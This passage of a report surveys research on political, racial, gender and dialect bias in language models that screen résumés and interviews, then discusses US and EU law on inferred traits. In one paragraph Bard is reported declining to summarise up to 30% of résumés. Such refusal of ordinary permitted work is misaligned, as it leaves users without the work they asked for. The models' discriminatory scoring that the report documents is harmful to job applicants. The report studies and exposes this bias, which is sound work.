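People exaggerated too, but every model exaggerated more on average. The figures varied a lot between questions, and for Llama 3 8B the standard deviation was almost four times the average. In a separate check, GPT-4 exaggerated Democrats' positions more than Republicans', placing Democrats about 1.5 points further left than they placed themselves and Republicans about 0.5 points further right.

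Two of the questions show how distinctiveness might cause this. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the most distinctive was 6, and GPT-3.5's estimate was 2 points too high. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer, and the model's estimate was only 0.9 points too high. The theory predicts this difference, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern.

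Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. The survey averages describe voters, but the models placed "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", whose politicians may hold stronger views than their supporters. The survey file also combines answers from several decades. If the parties have moved apart, a model that describes them as they are now will look extreme compared with the combined figures and with people's estimates from earlier years.

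Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts that might reduce the distortion. One explained the heuristic before the question, one asked for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked it to revise. They judged the prompts by a different measure, κ. To calculate it, they found the answer that best separated the model's Republicans from its Democrats. They took the ratio of the model's rate of giving that answer for Republicans to its rate for Democrats, then divided that ratio by the share of actual Republicans who chose the answer. The same calculation on the survey answers gave 17.8.

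| Model | No extra prompt | Explanation first | Asked for reasons | Asked to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

All three prompts greatly reduced κ for the four models that started high. They barely changed it for Qwen, and two of them raised it for Llama 3 8B, although the paper's summary says that κ was consistently highest without a prompt. Asking for reasons was the only change that lowered κ for all six models.

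However, κ depends heavily on how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers 6 for Republicans in all 20 runs and never for Democrats, and 20% of actual Republicans choose 6. The researchers add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 21 and κ is 105. If a prompt makes the model answer 6 in half the runs and 5 in the others, κ falls to 55, even though the average answer moves by only half a point. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B gave the same answer nearly every time on most questions, which helps explain their high scores. The prompts changed the answers, but a lower κ doesn't measure how much closer the models came to the survey.

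### Parties stated on the résumé

Exaggerated beliefs about parties could affect hiring if a model connected them with an applicant. A 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues made that connection easy by adding a sentence to each résumé saying the applicant was "proud to actively support" the Democratic or Republican Party through volunteer work. They then asked each model whether the résumé suited a job category. For résumés that did belong to the category, the table shows the difference between the parties in each model's acceptance rate, in percentage points.

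| Model | Information technology | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (first version) | 47.1 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| Claude, with an equal-opportunity statement | 48.3 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| Claude 2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Bard | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The first version of Claude favoured Democrats, and its gaps between the parties were far larger than any racial gap in the audits of names. When the researchers extended the test to 24 job categories, the difference between the parties was statistically significant in 23 for Claude and in four for Bard. GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats by 30 points for teaching jobs.

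Adding an equal-opportunity statement did not reduce the political gap, but it cut Claude's gap for pregnancy from 28–45 points to 2–5. Such statements in the United States usually mention sex and race but often leave out politics, so the model may have learned to apply them to pregnancy and not to party affiliation. An employer who tests an instruction on one trait can't assume that it will work for another.

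These results are out of date. Claude 2, released the same year, had much smaller gaps, and many newer models have since replaced it. The experiment also compared Democrats only with Republicans, not with candidates whose résumés mentioned no party, so we can't tell whether Claude rewarded one side, penalised the other or penalised any mention of politics.

In *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2015) tested human employers by sending 1,200 résumés in response to job advertisements in one very conservative and one very liberal American county. Some of the résumés signalled a party. Applicants from the local minority party received fewer callbacks than applicants who signalled no party, while those from the majority party did not do significantly better than that group. If models learned a similar pattern from text, their preference might change with the job's location, which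 Veldanda and colleagues did not vary.

The researchers looked for reasons in Alpaca, a small open model that also treated the two parties differently. They had it complete a sentence explaining why a résumé was unsuitable, and at each step chose the word whose probability rose most because of the added political statement. One completion stated that being a Republican "may be a conflict of interest for some employers". But the prompt already stated that the résumé was unsuitable, so Alpaca was supplying a reason on request, which may not be why it rejected anyone.

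Another possible explanation is that models associate one party with better qualities. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or politician named, and asked which was more plausible. The models linked positive descriptions to the Democrats 600 times and the Republicans 48 times, and negative ones to the Democrats 43 times and the Republicans 580 times. Many of the descriptions concerned honesty, competence and leadership, which employers also care about. But as with the forced choices in Sydney, a very slight preference may have produced these lopsided counts. The sentences were also about parties and their leaders, and a model might not extend these associations to an accountant who votes for one of the parties.

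Summaries removed much of the political information. GPT-3.5 kept the party statement in 2% to 13% of its summaries, depending on the job and the applicant's name. Claude kept it in 18% to 38%, and Bard in 20% to 36% of those it wrote, though Bard declined to summarise up to 30% of these résumés. None of the three models showed a significant difference by political affiliation when judging the summaries. An employer who summarises applications first may therefore lose the party statement by accident, but a volunteer role that only hints at a party could stay in as relevant experience.

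### Applicants from Texas and California

Most résumés include a location, which can hint at an applicant's politics. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, with applicants from California, New York, Texas, Florida and Georgia. On a 100-point scale, women scored about 0.45 points higher than men overall, and Black men scored about 0.3 points lower than White men. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, a Black man was 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than a similar White man.

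The researchers then compared results across the five states. The advantage for women was larger in California and New York, which they classed as Democratic, and the penalty for Black men appeared larger in the other three, which they classed as Republican. They propose that GPT may adjust its social attitudes to the politics it infers from the setting, but call the evidence only suggestive because there were so few states and the prompts never mentioned politics.

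A Georgia address is a weak sign of an applicant's politics, because the state voted only narrowly for Joe Biden in 2020, the election the researchers used to classify the states. States also differ in their industries, wages and populations, and any of these could change how a model reads a résumé. Comparing applicants from liberal and conservative counties in the same state would remove some of these differences.

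An and colleagues also address a different question from the 2023 audit. They show that gaps by race and gender may depend on location, not that GPT prefers applicants from Democratic states. Even if a model did guess an applicant's party from their state, it would often be wrong. Donald Trump won Texas in 2020 with about 52% of the vote, so almost half of Texan voters did not vote for him.

### An experiment on inferred politics

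No audit found so far tests whether a model's hiring decisions change when it is given only indirect cues to an applicant's party. The most recent audits leave politics out. For example, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) inserts a name, pronouns, an affiliation, languages and phrases about leadership and colleagues into otherwise identical résumés, but describes none of these cues as political.

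The closing sections that Tan and colleagues wrote for Singapore could serve as a template. The hardest part would be choosing details that involve the same work and differ mainly in their politics. A hunting club may suggest a Republican, but it also suggests a man from a rural area, and a church group suggests a religion. A closer match would be one applicant who restores wetlands with a duck hunters' association and another who does so with a climate group. Researchers would first use a survey to check that members of the two groups vote differently and that readers expect them to.

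Each résumé would need four kinds of version:

- one that states a party, to show whether the model reacts to politics at all
- several that only hint at a party, with different details for each side
- one with equally long details that suggest no party
- one that combines hints from both sides

The applicants should fall slightly short of the requirements, and few should pass, so that a small preference can change the result. The model would score each résumé separately, for jobs in both liberal and conservative places. In a separate conversation, it would guess the applicant's party or answer "cannot tell."

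The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a model can infer the right party from a résumé about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o could from one general Reddit text, and weights its reaction to each party by that probability. The applicant would then be 60% likely to be a Democrat after a Democratic hint and 40% likely after a Republican one, so the gap should be about a fifth of the gap for stated parties. That would be up to 9 points for the first version of Claude and about 1.6 points for Claude 2. Detecting a 1.6-point gap would take roughly 15,000 résumés for each party if half of them passed, or fewer with closely matched pairs. A model that treated its best guess as certain would produce a larger gap.

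If a gap did appear, researchers would have to show that politics caused it. They could check whether the details that point most strongly to a party also produce the largest gaps. They could also edit the model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did for race. This might work for politics because earlier work cited by Neruda and colleagues found that models represent political perspective along roughly linear directions in their activations. If removing the party direction closed the gap between the duck hunters and the climate group, but left a gap between rural and urban applicants with the same politics, the model would probably have been responding to party.

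## Whether different cues for the same group give the same result

An experiment on inferred politics would need several cues for each party, because a model might respond differently to a hunting club than to a pickup truck. Audits of race and gender have the same problem. Most vary one kind of cue, usually a name, and report how a model treats Black applicants or women. That conclusion holds beyond names only if other cues for the same group would have given the same result.

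### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. A vocabulary test, for example, is a poor measure of intelligence for people who have just started learning the language. In an audit, the cue serves as the test, and it should measure how a model's behaviour depends on a person's group.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks of a measure's validity. Different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different things should give different results (discriminant validity). *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to cues for race and gender in the United States.

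They gave 14,440 requests for advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The user asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or with a dollar figure. The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways:

- a first name in a line of stored information, such as "User name is Tyrone"
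- a label in the same place, such as "User is a Black male"
- earlier messages between a chatbot and a real person from the group, such as a question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power
- for Black users only, a translation of the request into African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many but not all Black Americans speak

To compare two cues, they calculated how much each one changed the model's answer to every request, then correlated the two sets of changes. A correlation of 1 means the changes rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

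| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same group | 0.99 |
| Messages from two datasets, same group | 0.92 |
| Names and labels, same group | 0.84 |
| Earlier messages and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The models' answers depended more on how the researchers signalled race than on which race they signalled. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with a single cue doesn't measure a stable pattern in how a model treats a group, and that such a pattern may not exist.

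The correlations overstate how good the name lists are. Black and White names also correlate at about 0.99 with each other, so most of what the lists share must come from adding any name at all. Names and labels have the same format, while the dialect cue rewrites the request, which may explain some of the difference between 0.84 and 0.49. Subtracting the answers for White users from those for Black users before comparing cues would remove these effects.

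A high correlation also doesn't rule out a gap between groups. Suppose Black names change the chance of a "yes" to three questions by +10, 0 and −10 percentage points, and White names change it by +12, +2 and −8. The correlation is exactly 1, but the chance of a "yes" is 2 points higher for White names on every question.

The researchers also compared the average outcomes for Black and White users. Names and earlier messages usually produced little or no gap, while dialect and labels often produced one. When giving legal advice, Llama was less likely to give Black users a favourable answer, but the size of the gap varied with the cue. GPT-5.2's legal answers appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others, although the requests were the same. This is stronger evidence against relying on one cue than the correlations are.

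### Signal strength, class and style

Some cues may have little effect because the model doesn't connect them with a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama to name the user's race and counted how often it correctly identified Black users.

| Cue to a Black user | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% |
| Dialect | 14.8% |
| First name | 4.8% to 11.5%, depending on the list |
| Earlier messages | 0.13% to 1.7% |

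Without a label, Llama nearly always answered "White". In Gaebler and colleagues' study, models usually matched a name to the intended race more than 90% of the time. However, those names appeared on job applications, while Llama was given only a first name beside a question on a topic such as weight loss. An auditor therefore can't assume that a name that worked in one experiment will signal the same group in another. The caution about direct questions applies here too, since a model that answers "White" may still respond to a cue.

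Cues also carry information besides race. Names suggest social class, so a lower score for a name common among poorer Black families may be partly a penalty for poverty. Cues can also change a prompt's reading level. Adding earlier messages raised it by about five school grades, while translation into African American English lowered it by 0.65 of a grade. Both the reading level and the race Llama named helped predict its advice, and the race it named had a larger effect than the race the researchers intended.

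Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really use, and controlling for class and style. They studied advice to users, not hiring, and none of their cues was a hobby or a college. The closest was a person's earlier messages, which often concern their interests. The results are a good reason to doubt that a name audit predicts how a model will react to hobbies on an anonymised résumé, but the study didn't measure how much reactions to names and hobbies differ.

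### African American English

Dialect contrasts more clearly with names. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker.

One set of texts consisted of 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations into Standard American English. One tweet read "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt about the person who said it and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word. For these matched pairs, the association between a word and the dialect is:

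association = average of log(P(word | African American English) ÷ P(word | Standard American English))

A positive number means that the word is more likely after text in African American English. For occupations, the average was slightly negative, so the models were on average slightly less likely to link speakers of the dialect with a job. The jobs they linked most strongly with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and those they linked least included psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

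When Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them most strongly with positive adjectives such as "brilliant", but the adjectives the models associated most strongly with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing could adequately explain the results.

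Dialect bias has persisted in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate two dialect versions of the same tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the average difference between the ratings of a tweet's two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The models rated the Standard American English versions as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69, even though they rated each version separately.

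Showing the model both versions together generally increased the effect, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek. Dialect may therefore affect hiring software more when it compares candidates in pairs than when it scores them one at a time. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the bias by training Llama to give both versions the rating it had given the standard one. When the trained model compared the versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

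Kondapally and colleagues also report that telling the models which dialect a tweet was in often increased the bias, which they see as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The label increased bias for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini when they compared tweets side by side, but reduced it for DeepSeek and Llama when they rated tweets separately. Both papers' results can be true, because the experiments also made different things explicit. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and added its name, which may have drawn attention to it.

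### Names and dialect on the same models

Name audits and dialect studies are hard to compare because they usually use different models and questions. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) largely avoids this problem by testing both cues on the same 19 models. In one experiment, Törnberg put names into 211 short biographies. In another, the models read 15 introductions, each written in both Standard and African American English, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the person was hireable.

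Black names raised the share of "yes" answers on hireability by an average of 3.1 percentage points compared with White names, but African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. Both effects appeared in all 19 models, so an auditor who inferred the effect of dialect from names alone would have got its direction wrong for every model.

The result also depended on the question asked. The same Black names that made people seem more hireable made them seem 6 points less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the best-known form of hiring discrimination but have left other stereotypes in place.

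The dialect penalty may be partly a judgment about writing. The gap was 77 points when the question was whether the tone was professional, and an employer might expect a formal introduction from an applicant. Törnberg's experiment included no other dialect, so it can't separate a reaction to informal or non-standard writing from a reaction to race. The Appalachian English test by Hofmann and colleagues suggests that race also matters, but it used older models. Fifteen introductions are also a small sample, although the agreement among the models makes the direction of the gap convincing.

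### Indian and British interviews

Few people write a résumé in dialect, but a person's way of speaking is hard to remove from an interview transcript. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded job seekers in India and the United Kingdom answering typical interview questions. They transcribed the recordings with software and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5.

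Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower than the UK transcripts for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Median scores were 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. After Rao and colleagues adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, reading ease, and the use of hesitant and confident words, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

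The adjustment did not account for what people said. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors affected names, but they acknowledge that subtler errors could remain. Without ratings by human interviewers, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to bias and how much is due to differences in the answers or in transcription quality.

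The researchers also put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions of India, and found no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores. These names only distinguished groups within India, so the result doesn't show that speech matters and names don't. Putting British names on Indian transcripts would test whether a name can produce the same gap as the interviews.

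### Fourteen models and one exception

Names are still the most common cue in hiring audits, and in most recent results the models favour groups that human employers have tended to reject. Gao and colleagues ran the largest audit with this pattern. They matched invented candidates to 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and asked each model to decide, in one word, whether to arrange a phone call.

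Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters in which large American employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

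The researchers tested gender on 13 of the models. The race and gender results tend to go in the same direction, as in these six models, but the gaps can differ greatly in size.

| Model | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
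| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | not significant | not significant |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved it towards zero. The evidence for the second step comes mainly from OpenAI's models, which first favoured White names, then favoured Black names, and then showed no detectable gap. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, another recent model, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

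The first step is uncertain too, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit. Gaebler and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024 on teaching applications, and those models already tended to rate minority candidates and women higher. GPT-3.5 itself favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but women when An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100. The change between generations is probably real for some developers, but it did not happen all at once in 2024.

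### Several cues at once

Real applications combine cues. *Before a Human Reads the Name* made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed only in their cues to identity, which included some descriptive phrases. For example, one version described a woman as "understanding" and a "people manager", while the matching version described a man as "technical" and a "technical lead".

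Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The role with fairness training did not consistently reduce the gap.

To find out which cues caused the difference in salary, the researchers swapped the descriptions between the men's and women's versions of 300 résumés. The table shows how much the salary rose with a man's name, title and pronouns, and how much it rose with the descriptions written for men. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

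| Model | Male name, recruiter | Male description, recruiter | Male name, senior expert | Male description, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

The descriptions raised the salary in every case, but the names did so in only half. An audit of GPT-4o-mini that varied only the names would have found no difference, although the model gave higher salaries to the complete male versions. However, some of the male descriptions, such as "board committee chair", imply more senior work and might justify a higher estimate, so the effect of the wording isn't purely an effect of gender.

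Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. Asian versions received the highest salaries on average, and White and Native American versions the lowest. But when the researchers asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The lower salaries may therefore reflect cues that didn't convey the group, rather than a penalty for being White or Native American.

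### Why Singapore looks different

In Singapore, where Tan and colleagues used languages and hobbies as cues, models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest. This conflicts with the name audits because Caucasian applicants ranked above Malay and Indian ones, and men usually ranked above women. The high ranking of Chinese applicants is less of a conflict, since they are a majority in Singapore but a minority in the United States, and Asian versions also did best in the American salary experiment.

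One explanation is that developers train models to treat familiar cues fairly, or even overcorrect for them, but give less attention to subtler cues. Törnberg proposes that later training changed how models respond to names, as do Gao and colleagues, but neither study tested a model before and after that training. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models associated with African Americans when the group was named improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those associated with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This fits the explanation, although the two models may differ in other ways.

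The before-and-after comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* supports the idea that later training can create an advantage for women and Black candidates, but not the idea that this happens only with familiar cues. In the college experiment by Karvonen and Marks, Howard and Morehouse raised interview rates, as Black names did, which suggests that the advantage can extend beyond names. But these colleges are such well-known signals of race that training aimed at race could plausibly change how models respond to them without changing how they respond to a less obvious cue, such as a hobby.

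The difference could also come from the country. The Singapore résumés include groups that most American audits leave out, and a model may have learned separate stereotypes about them. Chen and Xiao's results for Sydney suggest that cultural details don't produce the same ranking everywhere, but their study differed from the Singapore one in too many other ways to attribute the change to the country. Replacing the hobbies and languages on the Singapore résumés with local names would be a better test because it would keep the jobs, groups and country the same.

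Different tasks can produce different results for gender, as screening scores and suggested salaries did in the Bocconi experiments. This may also be why men received higher salaries in *Before a Human Reads the Name* while women did better in many interview audits, though the paper did not test that explanation. Task differences explain the Singapore results less well, because pairwise comparisons and individual scores gave similar rankings there. They also can't explain why the same 19 models, answering the same question about hireability, favoured Black names but penalised African American English.

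## What employment and data protection law says about inferred traits

Suppose a hospital in the United States removes names, photographs and addresses from applications for nursing jobs, then has a model score the rest. The hospital doesn't give the model applicants' ethnicity, but the model scores résumés lower if they list Tamil as a language or mention membership of a Tamil cultural club. Of 100 applicants with a line like this, 30 get an interview, compared with 50 of 100 similar applicants without one. Whether the hospital has broken the law depends on where it is, and partly on why the line lowered the score.

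### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, without a good enough business reason.

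The hospital would be liable for disparate treatment if a manager had set the software to mark down Tamil to keep out Indian applicants. Liability is less clear if nobody chose the rule and the model inferred ethnicity by itself. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund on the grounds that women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but many individual women do not outlive the average man. By that reasoning, statistical discrimination by race or sex is disparate treatment even when the statistics are right. A model that lowers a nurse's score because it infers she is probably Indian seems to do much the same thing.

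In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), however, the Court held that acting on an employee's years of service is not the same as acting on age, even though the two usually rise together. The company had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he qualified for a pension that depended on his years of service. The Court left room for a claim against an employer that uses years of service as a stand-in for age.

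A disparate treatment claim may therefore depend on whether the model used ethnicity or reacted to the language line for some other reason. An experiment like Karvonen and Marks's, which edited models' internal representation of race, could help show which it was, but few rejected applicants could get access to the model's internals. Courts also haven't settled whether an inference inside a vendor's software counts as the employer's reason.

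A disparate impact claim fits the case better, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that the model inferred anything. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

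Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the hospital's selection-rate ratio of 0.60 would be good initial evidence. The hospital must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which would be difficult if its only explanation is that the model rates résumés higher when they don't list Tamil. Even if the hospital succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the hospital refuses to adopt, such as deleting the languages field from every résumé.

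A language model's score can't be neatly divided among the lines of a résumé, so an applicant may struggle to show which practice caused the harm. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows a court to treat a whole selection process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. An applicant who could run the model could also use a correspondence audit to isolate the effect of the language line, by comparing scores for résumés that differ only in that line.

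### The federal position since June 2026

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact theory. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact.

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. The opinion argues that because nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, employers will protect themselves by making decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009),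 in which New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and requires the employer to show only a rational link to a valid business purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, which puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer.

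Even on this narrow reading, the Tamil penalty might be illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that employers can be liable for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job, and marking down a nurse for speaking an extra language looks like such a practice. But the hospital would probably describe its practice as "using software to rank nurses", which is easy to defend as rational. The outcome could depend on which description the court adopts.

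The opinion does not change what applicants can argue in court. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Applicants can still file private lawsuits and bring claims under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. But the hospital's applicants can expect little help from federal investigators, and they may have to pay for the statistical analysis themselves.

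The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, says it has also removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's own rescission is projected to take effect in January 2027, and that the agency has said the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

### State rules that name proxies

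Title VII does not mention proxies, but some state rules do. The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated hiring, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait. They prohibit the use of an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis. In California, the hospital's applicants could therefore argue that Tamil is a proxy for ancestry or national origin without showing that the model represented either.

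The word "closely" in the definition of a proxy leaves room for dispute. Nearly everyone who lists Tamil as a native language has South Asian ancestry, but a model can also infer a trait from many cues that each correlate only weakly with it. The regulations' general ban on discriminatory systems may cover that case better than the definition does. The regulations also make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant evidence, including how good and recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

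An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected class, and requires them to give notice when they use it. The law names one proxy, the ZIP code, an American postal code that often reflects racial segregation in housing. An employer who deleted ZIP codes would comply with that clause but could still violate the broader ban on discriminatory effects because of the Tamil line.

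### The Workday case

Employers usually buy their screening software, so applicants have also sued the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's tools unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal court in California let most of the case proceed. The judge accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent of employers that delegate part of their hiring to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

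In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, allowing people with similar claims to join a single lawsuit. Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on which claims the plaintiffs could add (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law against a vendor based in California.

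The judge also allowed one plaintiff to add allegations that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave, or from patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and then screen people out. The alleged inference resembles the one in the Tamil case, but it is based on a gap in employment instead of a language. The judge did not assess whether the allegations were true.

Two other additions failed because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission. One was an Asian American applicant's claim of racial discrimination, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

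Workday has also disputed that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, and not just employees, bring impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not, HR Dive reports, but the California court ruled for the applicants. Law360's page tracking the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, lists news from 6 July 2026 that the judge had refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone.

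### Inferred traits in European law

If the hospital were in the European Union, its applicants could also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or political opinions. An organisation may process such data only under a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

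The Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-184/20 (2022) that data can count as special-category data even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published these declarations online. A partner's name doesn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader can often deduce it, so the Court treated publishing the name as processing special-category data.

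Two later rulings extended this reasoning. In a case about Meta (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company did not want to learn it. In a case about online pharmacies (C-21/23, 2024), it treated orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else, so a probable inference can be enough for the protection to apply.

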